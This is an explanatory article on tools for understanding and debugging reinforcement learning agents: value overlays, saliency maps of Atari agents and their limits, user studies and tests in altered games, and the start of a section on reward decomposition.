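# Visualising reinforcement learning agents for their designers: what to show beyond an overhead view

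## What an overhead view shows and what it hides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment to collect as much reward as it can. Such agents play video games, move robots and control traffic lights. An agent's designer sets its reward, environment and training. When the agent behaves oddly, the designer has to find out why, which is hard because the rule it has learned is usually stored in a neural network that nobody can read like ordinary code.

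Most designers begin by watching the agent in an overhead view, a picture of the environment from above that shows where the agent is, the path it has taken or how often it visits each place. This view takes almost no effort to produce, and it is often enough, for example to see that an agent is stuck in a corner. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), the field that tries to make agents' decisions understandable to people, have proposed many other views. Some are heat maps laid over the agent's input. Others chart the reward the agent predicts, show what is in its memory, or pick a few informative moments from hours of video. What these views could add depends on what the overhead view leaves out, and a very small environment is enough to work that out exactly.

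### The basic terms, in a corridor of eight cells

Suppose a grid is a single-row corridor of eight cells, numbered 1 to 8 from left to right. A small treasure worth 1 lies in cell 1 and a large treasure worth 10 in cell 8. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. The episode (one run from start to finish) ends when the agent reaches either treasure.

The state is the complete situation of the environment at a given step, which here is just the number of the agent's cell. An observation is what the agent receives about the state, which may be much less. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so the same image of a door could come from many different places. In the corridor, an agent that received only the colour of the floor beneath it could not tell cell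 4 from cell 5. An action is a move the agent can make, here left or right. A reward is the number the environment returns after an action, which here is 1 for entering cell 1, 10 for entering cell 8, and 0 for every other move.

Later rewards count for less. The discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The return from step t, which the agent learns to make as large as possible, is

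G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The reward for the next step counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. When γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 still counts as 0.86 after fifteen such multiplications. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent myopic.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes, such as "go right in every cell". The value of a state is the average return from following the policy from that state, and a value estimate is the agent's prediction of it. A well-trained agent in cell 7, one step from the large treasure, has a value estimate close to 10. A Q-value is the same kind of prediction for taking a given action in a given state. In cell 7, the Q-value of "right" is 10 and the Q-value of "left" is 9.80, because stepping left delays the treasure by two steps.

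Some agents compute Q-values and take the action with the highest one. Many modern agents instead have two separate outputs, an actor and a critic. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) explains that the actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates value and gives the actor feedback from which it improves. In cell 3, the actor might output "right, with probability 0.9" while the critic outputs 9.6. A display of Q-values shows the numbers that determine the first kind of agent's action, but a critic's value is a forecast that a trained actor doesn't need when choosing an action.

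### What a map can carry

A plain overhead view shows an agent's position, path and visit counts. These are reliable facts about behaviour, but they can mislead during training, when agents take random actions to explore. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a browser-based teaching tool that runs an agent on a five-by-five grid. By default, the agent picks its action at random on about three steps in ten, so a detour on the map looks the same whether it came from the policy or from chance. The tool therefore logs, for every step, whether the action was random and which action had the highest Q-value at that moment.

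Grids also have a long tradition of richer overlays. A classic example in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, reproduced in a web demonstration called *Gridworld*, shows a value in every cell of a five-by-five grid. Any action in cell A gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to cell A′, any action in cell B gives 5 and moves it to B′, and bumping into the edge gives −1. In its version, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that the value of B is higher than its immediate reward of 5 because the agent lands in B′, which also has positive value. A map of the rewards alone would not show this effect of what comes next.

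The other classic overlay is an arrow in each cell showing the policy's preferred action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes a short program that finds the action with the highest Q-value in each cell and prints it as a caret, a "v" or an angle bracket. Jueng's tool draws both overlays at once. It divides each cell into four triangles, one per action, coloured from red for a low Q-value through grey to green for a high one, and marks the preferred action with a white arrow. The grid has 25 cells and four actions, so all 100 Q-values fit on the screen.

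Overlays of this sort show much more than position and path, since they also cover cells that the agent did not enter on that run. But their accuracy depends on the agent's experience of those cells. Jueng let agents learn for 50,000 episodes and compared them with the exact solution. The preferred action was an optimal one in 98.5% of non-terminal cells on average. The largest error in value averaged 0.34 across ten runs, on a grid where the start has a value of 6.38. The errors were mainly in cells off the usual path, where the agent seldom went. A map of visit counts is therefore useful next to a map of values, because it shows which values are based on much experience and which on little.

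Showing one number per cell works only when the state is a position. If the agent can carry a key, every cell needs two values, one with the key and one without. Agents that learn from game screens have more states than anyone could draw, and many agents work on tasks that have no map. *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) describes an agent that balances a pendulum and receives three numbers, the sine and cosine of the angle and the speed of rotation. The designer watches a picture of a swinging rod, which the agent never receives. *Why? Why not? When?* (Mishra and colleagues, 2021) adapts the old overlays to such cases. Its interface, PolicyExplainer, draws each state as a circle, arranges the circles according to the features of the states, and colours them by the action the agent chose. Other panels show the value of each state and the Q-value of each action. However, distance on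 the screen no longer represents distance in the world.

### Three agents and two treasures

Suppose a designer trains three agents in the corridor. The healthy agent has a discount factor of 0.99 and receives the rewards as the designer set them. The clipped agent has the same discount factor, but its training code cuts every reward above 1 to 1. The short-sighted agent receives the full rewards but has a discount factor of 0.3. From cell 3, an agent can reach the small treasure on its second step, so that reward is multiplied by γ. It can reach the large treasure on its fifth step, so that reward is multiplied by γ⁴.

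| Agent | Small treasure | Large treasure | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.99⁴ × 10 = 9.61 | Large |
| Clipped | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.99⁴ × 1 = 0.96 | Small |
| Short-sighted | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.3⁴ × 10 = 0.081 | Small |

The clipped agent and the short-sighted agent both walk from cell 3 to cell 2 to cell 1, so their positions, paths and visit counts are the same at every step. A designer who has only the overhead view can see that something is wrong but cannot tell which fault the agent has.

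A designer who guesses the wrong cause may leave the real fault in place. Suppose the designer decides that the large treasure is not attractive enough and raises its reward to 100. This changes nothing for the clipped agent, because the code cuts 100 down to 1, as it did 10. For the short-sighted agent, the large treasure is now worth 0.81, which is more than 0.30, so the agent turns right. The designer may well conclude that the reward was the problem and not notice the bad discount factor until a treasure lies a little further away.

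Value estimates separate the two agents in the starting cell, where the clipped agent's estimate is 0.99 and the short-sighted agent's is 0.30. Written over the whole corridor, with arrows for the preferred actions, they also indicate the cause. These are the exact values that a fully trained agent would have:

| Agent | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
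| Healthy | → 9.51 | → 9.61 | → 9.70 | → 9.80 | → 9.90 | → 10.00 |
| Clipped | ← 1.00 | ← 0.99 | ← 0.98 | → 0.98 | → 0.99 | → 1.00 |
| Short-sighted | ← 1.00 | ← 0.30 | → 0.27 | → 0.90 | → 3.00 | → 10.00 |

No number in the clipped agent's row exceeds 1, even next to a treasure worth 10, which strongly suggests a problem with the rewards. The short-sighted agent has the right number in cell 7, so it did receive the treasure's full reward. But its numbers fall by more than two thirds with each step away from the treasure, which suggests a problem with the discount factor.

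The arrows of the two faulty agents differ only in cell 4, where the clipped agent turns back to the small treasure, which is nearer, and the short-sighted agent goes on to the large one. An overhead view could therefore distinguish them if the designer started an episode in cell 4, but the path from cell 3 gives the designer no reason to do so.

Both faults are realistic. DQN, the program DeepMind used to teach a neural network to play Atari video games, clipped all rewards to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same settings would work for every game. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) observed that an agent with clipped rewards maximises how often it is rewarded and ignores how much. A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points, but clipping reduces this to 1, the same as a single point in Pong. Clipping therefore changes the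 agent's objective and sometimes leads to a qualitatively different policy. Clipping and a discount factor of 0.3 are also among the faults in a repair benchmark that Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to build, as described in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*.

An agent can do its job perfectly and still have a low value estimate, so a low estimate is not in itself a fault. The agent in Jueng's tool starts in one corner of its grid and has to reach a goal worth 10 in the opposite corner, at least eight steps away, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. Agents with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.5 both learned to collect the best possible total. Yet the formula for the return gives the starting cell a value of 6.38 for the first and about −0.12 for the second. A designer therefore needs to know the discount factor to interpret the value estimates.

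Value estimates also do not settle every case in which two agents take the same path. The same grid contains two pits that end the episode, normally with a penalty of 10. Jueng changed this penalty into a reward and trained ten agents at each setting, with no human participants. All of them started in the same corner, and only the random numbers used in training differed. All ten agents ended up in a pit when the reward for falling in was 5, and again when it was 20. The pit becomes the better choice at a reward of 7.774. At 20, the behaviour is therefore correct, because the nearest pit is the best place to go under the rewards as written, and the fault lies with whoever wrote them. At 5, it is a failure of learning. From the starting corner, the pit is worth only about 4.0 and the goal is still worth 6.38, but the pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent never finds out about the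 goal.

The agent's own numbers are of limited use here. The agent with the reward of 5 can correctly predict a return of about 4.0 for the path it takes, but its estimates don't reveal that it missed a return of 6.38. Visit counts would show that it never reached the goal, but an agent that rightly prefers the pit may not reach the goal either. Jueng told the two cases apart by computing the optimal policy from the rules of the grid and comparing it with what the agents had learned. Even after building the tool and with every Q-value and arrow on the screen, Jueng admits to having first mistaken the failure of learning for a badly written reward. Murphy explains that computing an exact solution requires known rules and few enough states to list in a table. Designers of larger agents have to rely on what they can extract from the agent itself.

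### The questions a map leaves open

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) lists questions that people have when they debug an agent: why it took this action, what it is working to achieve, what its goal is for the next handful of actions, and what would have to change for it to act differently. Deshpande and Schneider add the question of which experiences during training shaped the policy. For choosing a view, most of this can be reduced to five questions. The verbs in them are shorthand for facts about a network. For example, what an agent "expects" is what its value output predicts.

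- What does it respond to? A path that bends around a pit does not reveal whether the agent reacts to the pit, to a wall beside it, or to nothing visible at all because it has learned a fixed sequence of moves. The usual proposal is a saliency map, a heat map of how much each part of the input affects an output of the network. Another is a counterfactual state, a slightly altered input for which the agent would have chosen a different action.

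- What does it expect? The two faulty agents in the corridor differ on exactly this point. The candidates are value estimates, Q-values for the actions the agent did not take, and predictions of the individual rewards or states to come.

- What does it remember? An agent that sees only the door in front of it has to carry something from step to step in order to know which door it is. An overhead view makes this easy to forget, since it gives the designer the whole maze at once, and a sensible move on poor information can look like a blunder from above. The relevant information is the internal state, the activations inside the network. Researchers either draw it as a cloud of points or train a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen concept from it.

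- What is it pursuing? Gyevnar and Towers describe a small world in which a soldier is supposed to protect a villager from skeletons. The soldier takes a step north, towards both the villager and a skeleton. That step fits an agent that protects villagers and equally one that only wants to kill skeletons. Reward decomposition splits a value estimate into parts, one for each type of reward, so that a designer can see which of them the agent is counting on. Other methods display the places or sub-goals that the agent is likely to reach next.

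- Where will it fail? One path is one episode, and a hundred paths on top of each other are a blur. A behaviour summary is a short selection of episodes or moments that stands for how the agent acts in general, including the situations it handles badly.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain. Of these, 176 explain the policy as a whole and 90 explain a single action. Only 13 explain a particular sequence of actions, which is what a designer has just seen when an agent walks into a pit. In 88 of the works on whole policies, researchers replace the network with a model people can read, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a short program, or train one from the start, so much of this work is not about display. For agents left unchanged, Saulières counts 32 works on saliency maps, which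 require image input, 13 on summaries made of selected sequences, and 8 on reward decomposition. Only 10 works cover interfaces and plots for the visual analysis of a policy.

Some of these methods add information to the overhead view itself. In one that Saulières describes, the agent drives a taxi on a grid, and colour marks the positions it aims to reach with its current action, with stronger colour for greater confidence.

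There are many methods, but much less evidence that any of them helps people. Of 238 papers in XRL proper, Saulières found 55 that tested their method in a user study, and the same number that compared it with another explanation method.

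## Saliency maps of Atari agents and a test of what people read into them

Researchers usually use saliency maps to find out what an agent responds to, and they have tried many of them on agents that play Atari games. Such an agent receives a reduced copy of the screen, so researchers can overlay its map directly on the game that a person watches.

### How to make a map by blurring

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a method that later studies often use or test. Their agents have an actor and a critic that share one network, which also has a memory that it carries from frame to frame. The method changes a small part of the picture, runs the network again and measures how far the output moves:

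1. Reduce the current frame to 80 by 80 grey pixels and make a blurred copy of it.
2. Pick a position and mix the blurred copy into the original around it. The altered frame is Φ = I × (1 − M) + A × M, where I is the original, A is the blurred copy and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. The mask M is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so the blur is strongest at the chosen position and fades with distance.
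3. Give the network the altered frame in place of the current one, and leave all earlier frames as they were.
4. Take half the squared change in the output. For the critic this is ½(V − V′)², where V is the value estimate before the blur and V′ the estimate after it. For the actor it is ½ Σ (z − z′)², summed over all actions, where z is an action's logit, the raw score that the network then converts into a probability.
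5. Repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down, which makes about 256 positions, and enlarge the results to the size of the frame. The actor's map goes over the game in blue and the critic's in red.

Covering each position with a grey square would be simpler, but a square adds edges and a colour that the network may react to. A blur mostly removes information. When it falls on the ball in Pong, the ball is still there, but its exact position is less clear.

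Here is an example with made-up numbers, for a Pong agent with only two actions:

| What the blur covers | Logit of "up" | Logit of "down" | Probability of "up" | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | |
| Ball | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.625 |
| Opponent's paddle | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.625 |
| Displayed score | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 1.0 |

Blurring the ball makes "up" less likely and blurring the opponent's paddle makes it more likely, but both get the same saliency because squaring removes the sign. The displayed score gets the highest saliency, even though blurring it doesn't change the agent's choice, because both logits rise by the same amount and the probabilities depend only on the difference between them. So a bright spot shows that the logits changed, but not in which direction or whether the action probabilities changed.

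### Gradient maps, object maps and how far to trust them

Before 2018, the main tool was the gradient map, or Jacobian map, which shows for each pixel how fast an output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Gradients are quick to compute and have an exact mathematical meaning. However, the tiny changes with the largest effect often add up to a picture that could never occur in the game, and Greydanus and colleagues give this as the reason these maps are hard to read.

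Researchers still use saliency maps. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) computes gradient maps for both the policy and the value estimate, marks every pixel above a threshold, and reports the fraction of pixels below it. This fraction measures how concentrated a map is, but not whether it highlights the right things.

An object map measures saliency for whole objects. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes how a program finds known objects by comparing the frame with stored templates, paints over an object with the background colour and records the change in the Q-values. This gives one number per object, which is easier to compare than many highlighted pixels. But the method only covers objects that have a template.

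*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five perturbation methods on agents for four Atari games. These agents output Q-values and have no separate actor. In one of two checks on whether the maps reflect the network, Huber and colleagues replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A faithful map should then change a great deal. Maps made with the formula of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer has the most direct effect on the action. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change in the chosen action's output, the maps depended on that layer much more. They think the original formula picks up general changes across all the outputs, much like the displayed score in the example above.

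In the other check, they covered the whole frame and then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels that a map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's original output should return quickly. No method did best in every case, and the results depended heavily on what covered the frame. One method makes its maps by sliding a patch of a single colour, such as black, over the frame. For the Q-value of the Ms. Pac-Man agent, this method's maps scored 3.08 with a black cover, against 0.53 for a random map. With a cover of random noise, they scored 0.54, below the random map's 0.85.

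The best method also depended on which output was being explained. The sliding patch with a black cover did well at finding what affects the value of the whole situation, while SARFA, a method that isolates the effect on the chosen action, was mostly better at finding what makes one action preferable to another. A designer therefore needs to decide which of these to explain before choosing a map.

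### What the maps suggested about three games

Pong is a tennis game in which each side moves a paddle up and down. The agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" the opponent could not return. After watching it play without saliency maps, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

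They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps. While the ball approached and the agent moved its paddle into position, its output depended almost entirely on the paddle and not on the ball. After the shot, all the saliency was around the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfit to this one opponent. They thought nobody could have worked this out from the agent's behaviour alone.

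The agent's memory could also explain this map. The method blurs only the current frame, so if the network has already worked out the ball's course from earlier frames, blurring the ball in the current one may change very little. The map is good evidence that the ball's image in that frame hardly mattered, but it doesn't establish that the agent was following a fixed series of moves. An agent doing that would also keep making those moves if the ball vanished for longer, and Greydanus and colleagues did not report such a test.

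In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. In one frame, Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic's map was nearly empty. Twenty frames later, the map was bright at the far left of the wall, and it stayed bright there for the next 70 frames. They interpreted this as a "tunneling mode" that the agent enters or leaves within a single frame.

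Their Ms. Pac-Man example is closest to what a designer does. Several half-trained agents kept running into ghosts. The maps were bright along the corridors of the maze and dark on the ghosts and on Ms. Pac-Man herself. This led Greydanus and colleagues to look at the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it. A designer could easily check this and add a penalty. The missing penalty is only a guess at what caused the pattern on the map, but the map was still useful because it gave them a reason to look at the rewards.

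### Hint pixels: a planted fault and 31 students

Greydanus and colleagues built an agent that succeeds for the wrong reasons to test whether a saliency map can expose it. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame and trained the agent to predict a strong expert agent's actions. The brightness of the pixels showed which action the expert would most probably take. The agent's reliance on these hints is a planted fault, a known defect that researchers put into an agent to see whether a view helps people find it. They trained a control agent the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. Both kinds of agent reached human scores or better, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell them apart by watching them play. The two kinds of agent had clearly different saliency maps in all three games they tried.

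They then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University, whom they describe as non-experts. The students watched videos of both agents playing Breakout, answered questions, watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. When asked which agent had the more robust strategy, they replied as follows:

| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
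| Video with saliency map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

After seeing the maps, 18 students answered correctly, up from 11. Eight still preferred the overfit agent, and five could not tell, the same number as before.

The students also said what visual information they thought each agent mainly used. For the overfit agent, 67.7% named the ball when they had no maps, and the same share named the hint pixels when they had them. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% without maps to 32.3% with them. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this drop to the maps showing that the agent's output also depended on the paddle and the bricks.

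The result is encouraging, but the design has weak points. Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice, so a second look may account for part of the improvement. The students also had a faulty agent and a normal one side by side, whereas a designer usually has one agent and doesn't know whether it has a fault. The fault involved a row of dots that didn't belong in the game, so it was easy to recognise once the map highlighted the dots.

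### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. Eight of the claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, including those about the kill shot. In all 46, the researchers took a bright area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained why the agent behaves as it does.

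Only 3 of the 46 claims came with any further experiment, even though such a check can take little effort. In one of these, the researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet right next to it. The agent went past without eating the pellet.

Some of the claims would be hard to test at all. One paper states that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that nobody could say what observation would prove this wrong. They recommend putting every claim into a fixed form:

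{things X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the tunnel in Breakout, the claim becomes that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. This claim is testable because, if the agent does identify tunnels, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be salient in much the same way.

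To test such predictions, the researcher has to change the game, not just the picture. No state of the game could produce a blurred ball, so the network may react to one in ways unrelated to normal play. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. They made gradient, perturbation and object maps for each test.

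### Three tests in altered games

To test the tunnel in Breakout, they shifted the whole wall of bricks sideways. If the agent had a general concept of a tunnel, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. They then moved the ball and paddle too, and tried mirror images of the frame, but the saliency pattern still did not carry over. The saliency depended on where the tunnel was, not just on whether there was one.

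This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The agent may still have a narrower habit, since if it always digs in the same place, it might recognise a tunnel only there. The test also compared saliency maps and did not measure whether the agent aimed the ball at the relocated tunnel, which is what the claim was about.

The test of the displayed score in Amidar did measure behaviour. The score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, so a viewer might suppose that the agent uses it to tell where it is on its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways, ran the agent 50 times for up to 1,000 steps, and recorded its reward and the saliency of the score. For each kind of map, they correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together, and 0 that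 they have no linear relation.

| Displayed score | Object map | Perturbation map |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Jumps to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Stays fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The gradient maps also gave weak correlations. Even the 0.286 for the fixed score accounts for only about 8% of the variation. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, so the map correctly highlighted the score as important. But the score stayed about as bright when the agent did badly as when it did well. Its brightness didn't show what the agent used the score for, or how much harm a wrong number would do.

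Enemies in Amidar appeared to light up on the saliency map when they came close, which suggests that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of all five enemies over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved the enemies closer and further away themselves. A negative correlation between distance and saliency means that closer enemies are more salient.

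| Kind of map | Normal play, range over five enemies | After moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.298 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Perturbation | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 |

The researchers concluded that distance has no real effect on saliency. In the perturbation maps, all five correlations between distance and saliency were negative in normal play, so closer enemies did tend to look brighter. But when the researchers moved the enemies, some of the correlations were positive and some negative. Something else that tends to happen when an enemy is near probably produced the weak link in normal play.

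Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. A map is a good source of guesses, but each guess needs its own test. Three plausible guesses did not hold up when tested, though the evidence comes from two agents on two games and can't show how often such guesses are wrong.

### Why a planted cue stands out and a strategy doesn't

The hint pixels were an easy case for a saliency map. They sat apart from the game, and an agent could use them only by copying the action they revealed, so knowing that the agent depended on them was enough to know its strategy. The control agent also showed what the map should look like. Maps of ordinary games are harder to interpret because most of the objects they highlight are ones a good player would also watch, and an agent can use each of them in several ways.

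Pong is again the clearest example. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents that trained against an opponent whose paddle always followed the ball. They beat that opponent easily, but against a human, or an opponent that followed the ball only part of the time, they did no better than random play. They had apparently been using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

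Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same shortcut in the Atari version of Pong, where the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. The maps of their agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, the agents dropped to the level of random play.

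A viewer who sees the opponent's paddle light up will probably assume that the agent is looking for a gap to aim at. The same bright spot appears if the agent uses that paddle to work out where the ball is. The map also tests only one region at a time. If two objects carry nearly the same information, the network may manage without either one as long as it has the other, and both will then look less important than they are.

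An agent might fail on a Pong screen without an opponent just because the screen is unfamiliar, so Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They also showed that the game is playable without seeing the opponent. After they removed the opponent from the inputs of an agent of their own design and retrained it, the agent could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent.

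They had originally discovered the shortcut by reading a decision tree, not a saliency map. Their own kind of agent uses a human-readable tree to choose its actions, and the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for shortcuts of this kind in other Atari games. They made 15 games simpler or slightly different, for example by stopping all the cars on a road the player has to cross. About 130 people practised the original games and then played the new versions, and their scores rose on 13 of the 15. Nearly all the agents did much worse on most of the new versions, and even IMPALA, one of the more robust, lost more than half its performance on 10. Blüml and colleagues say the Pong maps mislead viewers into thinking that the agent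 attends to all the relevant objects. They argue that only changing the game will reveal a shortcut in agents of this sort.

### Measuring saliency over the whole of training

Some recent work tries to make saliency maps useful with less subjective interpretation. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) reduce each map to a few numbers and track them as the agent learns. They label the objects in a fixed set of 50 frames, add up the saliency on each object and average the results. They call an object's share of the total saliency "attention". Because the frames stay the same throughout training, any change in the shares must come from the network. The maps come mainly from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, layer by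 layer, back to the pixels.

They trained agents on four Atari games with four learning algorithms. In Breakout, all the agents' attention soon shifted from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle, before their results had noticeably improved. Later, the attention of the agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, returned to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of it. With the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO, the bricks ended up with about 20%.

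Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO played as before. Changing the colour of the wall or the displayed score, which none of the agents attended to much, made no measurable difference. QR-DQN had earned about as much reward as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so this weakness could not be seen from its final result.

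A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball brought a reward. In another, the agent also earned a reward for hitting the second ball, and that ball got most of its attention. When an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one that got more of its attention. Even where the second ball was worth nothing, agents gave it some attention and sometimes went after it. A designer would want to know about this habit, which the reward total might not reveal.

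The third experiment is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press the button that matched a colour on a display. The buttons stayed in place in one version and moved in the other. Agents with moving buttons gave more attention to the image of the buttons, which Beylier and colleagues take as a sign that agents with fixed buttons had come to rely on the felt position of the arm. But the agents with moving buttons had also learned the task much less well, averaging −4.5 against 76.4. Some of the difference in attention may reflect how well each group had learned the task.

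The main results on Atari and the two-ball game were the same with three other kinds of saliency map, which partly answers the worry about choosing a method. But the approach needs someone to decide in advance which objects to count, and it handles relations such as distance or speed badly. The shortcut in Pong is a relation between the heights of the two paddles. A large share of saliency on the opponent's paddle might make a designer suspicious, but the designer would still have to test the agent in a changed game to find out how it was using the paddle. The work involved no human participants, so there is no evidence yet that designers find faults faster with these charts.

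### Evaluations from 2026

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to driving. It compares attention weights, which set how much each part of the scene contributes inside the network, across three agents that differ only in their reward. The route received 33.5% of the attention in an agent rewarded for following it, and 16.4% in an agent that also had other rewards and penalties, including a penalty for coming close to a collision. It received 7.1% in an agent with no reward for the route, but this figure comes from only three driving scenes, compared with 50 for each of the others.

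They also show that pooling data across scenes can hide how strongly attention is related to risk. When they pooled every time step from every scene, attention to other road users had a correlation of only 0.088 with the risk of collision. When they calculated the correlation within each scene and averaged it over the 31 scenes where the risk varied enough, it was 0.291. Quiet scenes and differences between places had hidden most of the link. They do not address whether attention explains the agent's decisions, so a designer can conclude from these figures that the reward has shaped the network, but not that the car brakes because of what it attends to.

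Researchers still read saliency maps in the older way. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes an agent that guides an aircraft around a no-fly zone, and interprets high saliency on the target as reflecting the agent's "precision and intent". It is hard to think of an observation that would count against this interpretation. It would be easy to test a claim that the agent would turn towards the target's new position if someone moved the target.

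A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows what a trained network truly relies on, so there is no correct answer to check a saliency map against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, note that Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps only where they had planted the cue themselves. Maier, Bayer and Krauss have rebuilt the Atari console, whose workings are completely known, so that researchers can compute gradients through it.

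In their first example, from Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere because the cannon's position changes in whole steps. A map made from this gradient would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect. A smoothed calculation correctly put all of the effect on the cannon. Maier and colleagues have so far explained only the console, not an agent that plays on it, and they say their system is not yet a benchmark for saliency methods.

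Tests in altered games are getting easier to run. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast set of Atari games for training agents, comes with ready-made modifications to them. In Pong, a designer can make the opponent move at random, freeze it after each return, or hold the displayed score at zero. If the opponent's paddle is bright on the saliency map, the designer can switch on the random opponent and see whether the agent still hits the ball.

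## Reward bars and saliency maps compared in a strategy game

A saliency map can suggest what an agent responds to, but it doesn't show what the agent expects to gain or lose. A Q-value shows this as a single number. Reward decomposition splits that number by type of reward, so a program can draw it as a set of bars. A laboratory experiment with 124 people compared reward bars with saliency maps, and two later projects combined the bars with selected moments or videos of the agent's behaviour.

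### Splitting a Q-value into bars

Designers often build a reward out of several types. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, gave the example of the video game Dota 2, where an agent's reward added up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. An agent normally receives only the total. With reward decomposition it receives each type separately, and the total is still their sum:

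R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action and c stands for each reward type in turn. A Q-value is the average of a discounted sum of rewards, so it splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Each component Q_c predicts only the future reward of type c. The agent learns all the components, adds them up for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

Here is an invented example. A delivery robot can take a shortcut across a busy yard or go the long way round, and it has three types of reward:

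| | Delivery | Energy | Collisions | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 9.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 | 4.0 |
| Long way | 8.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
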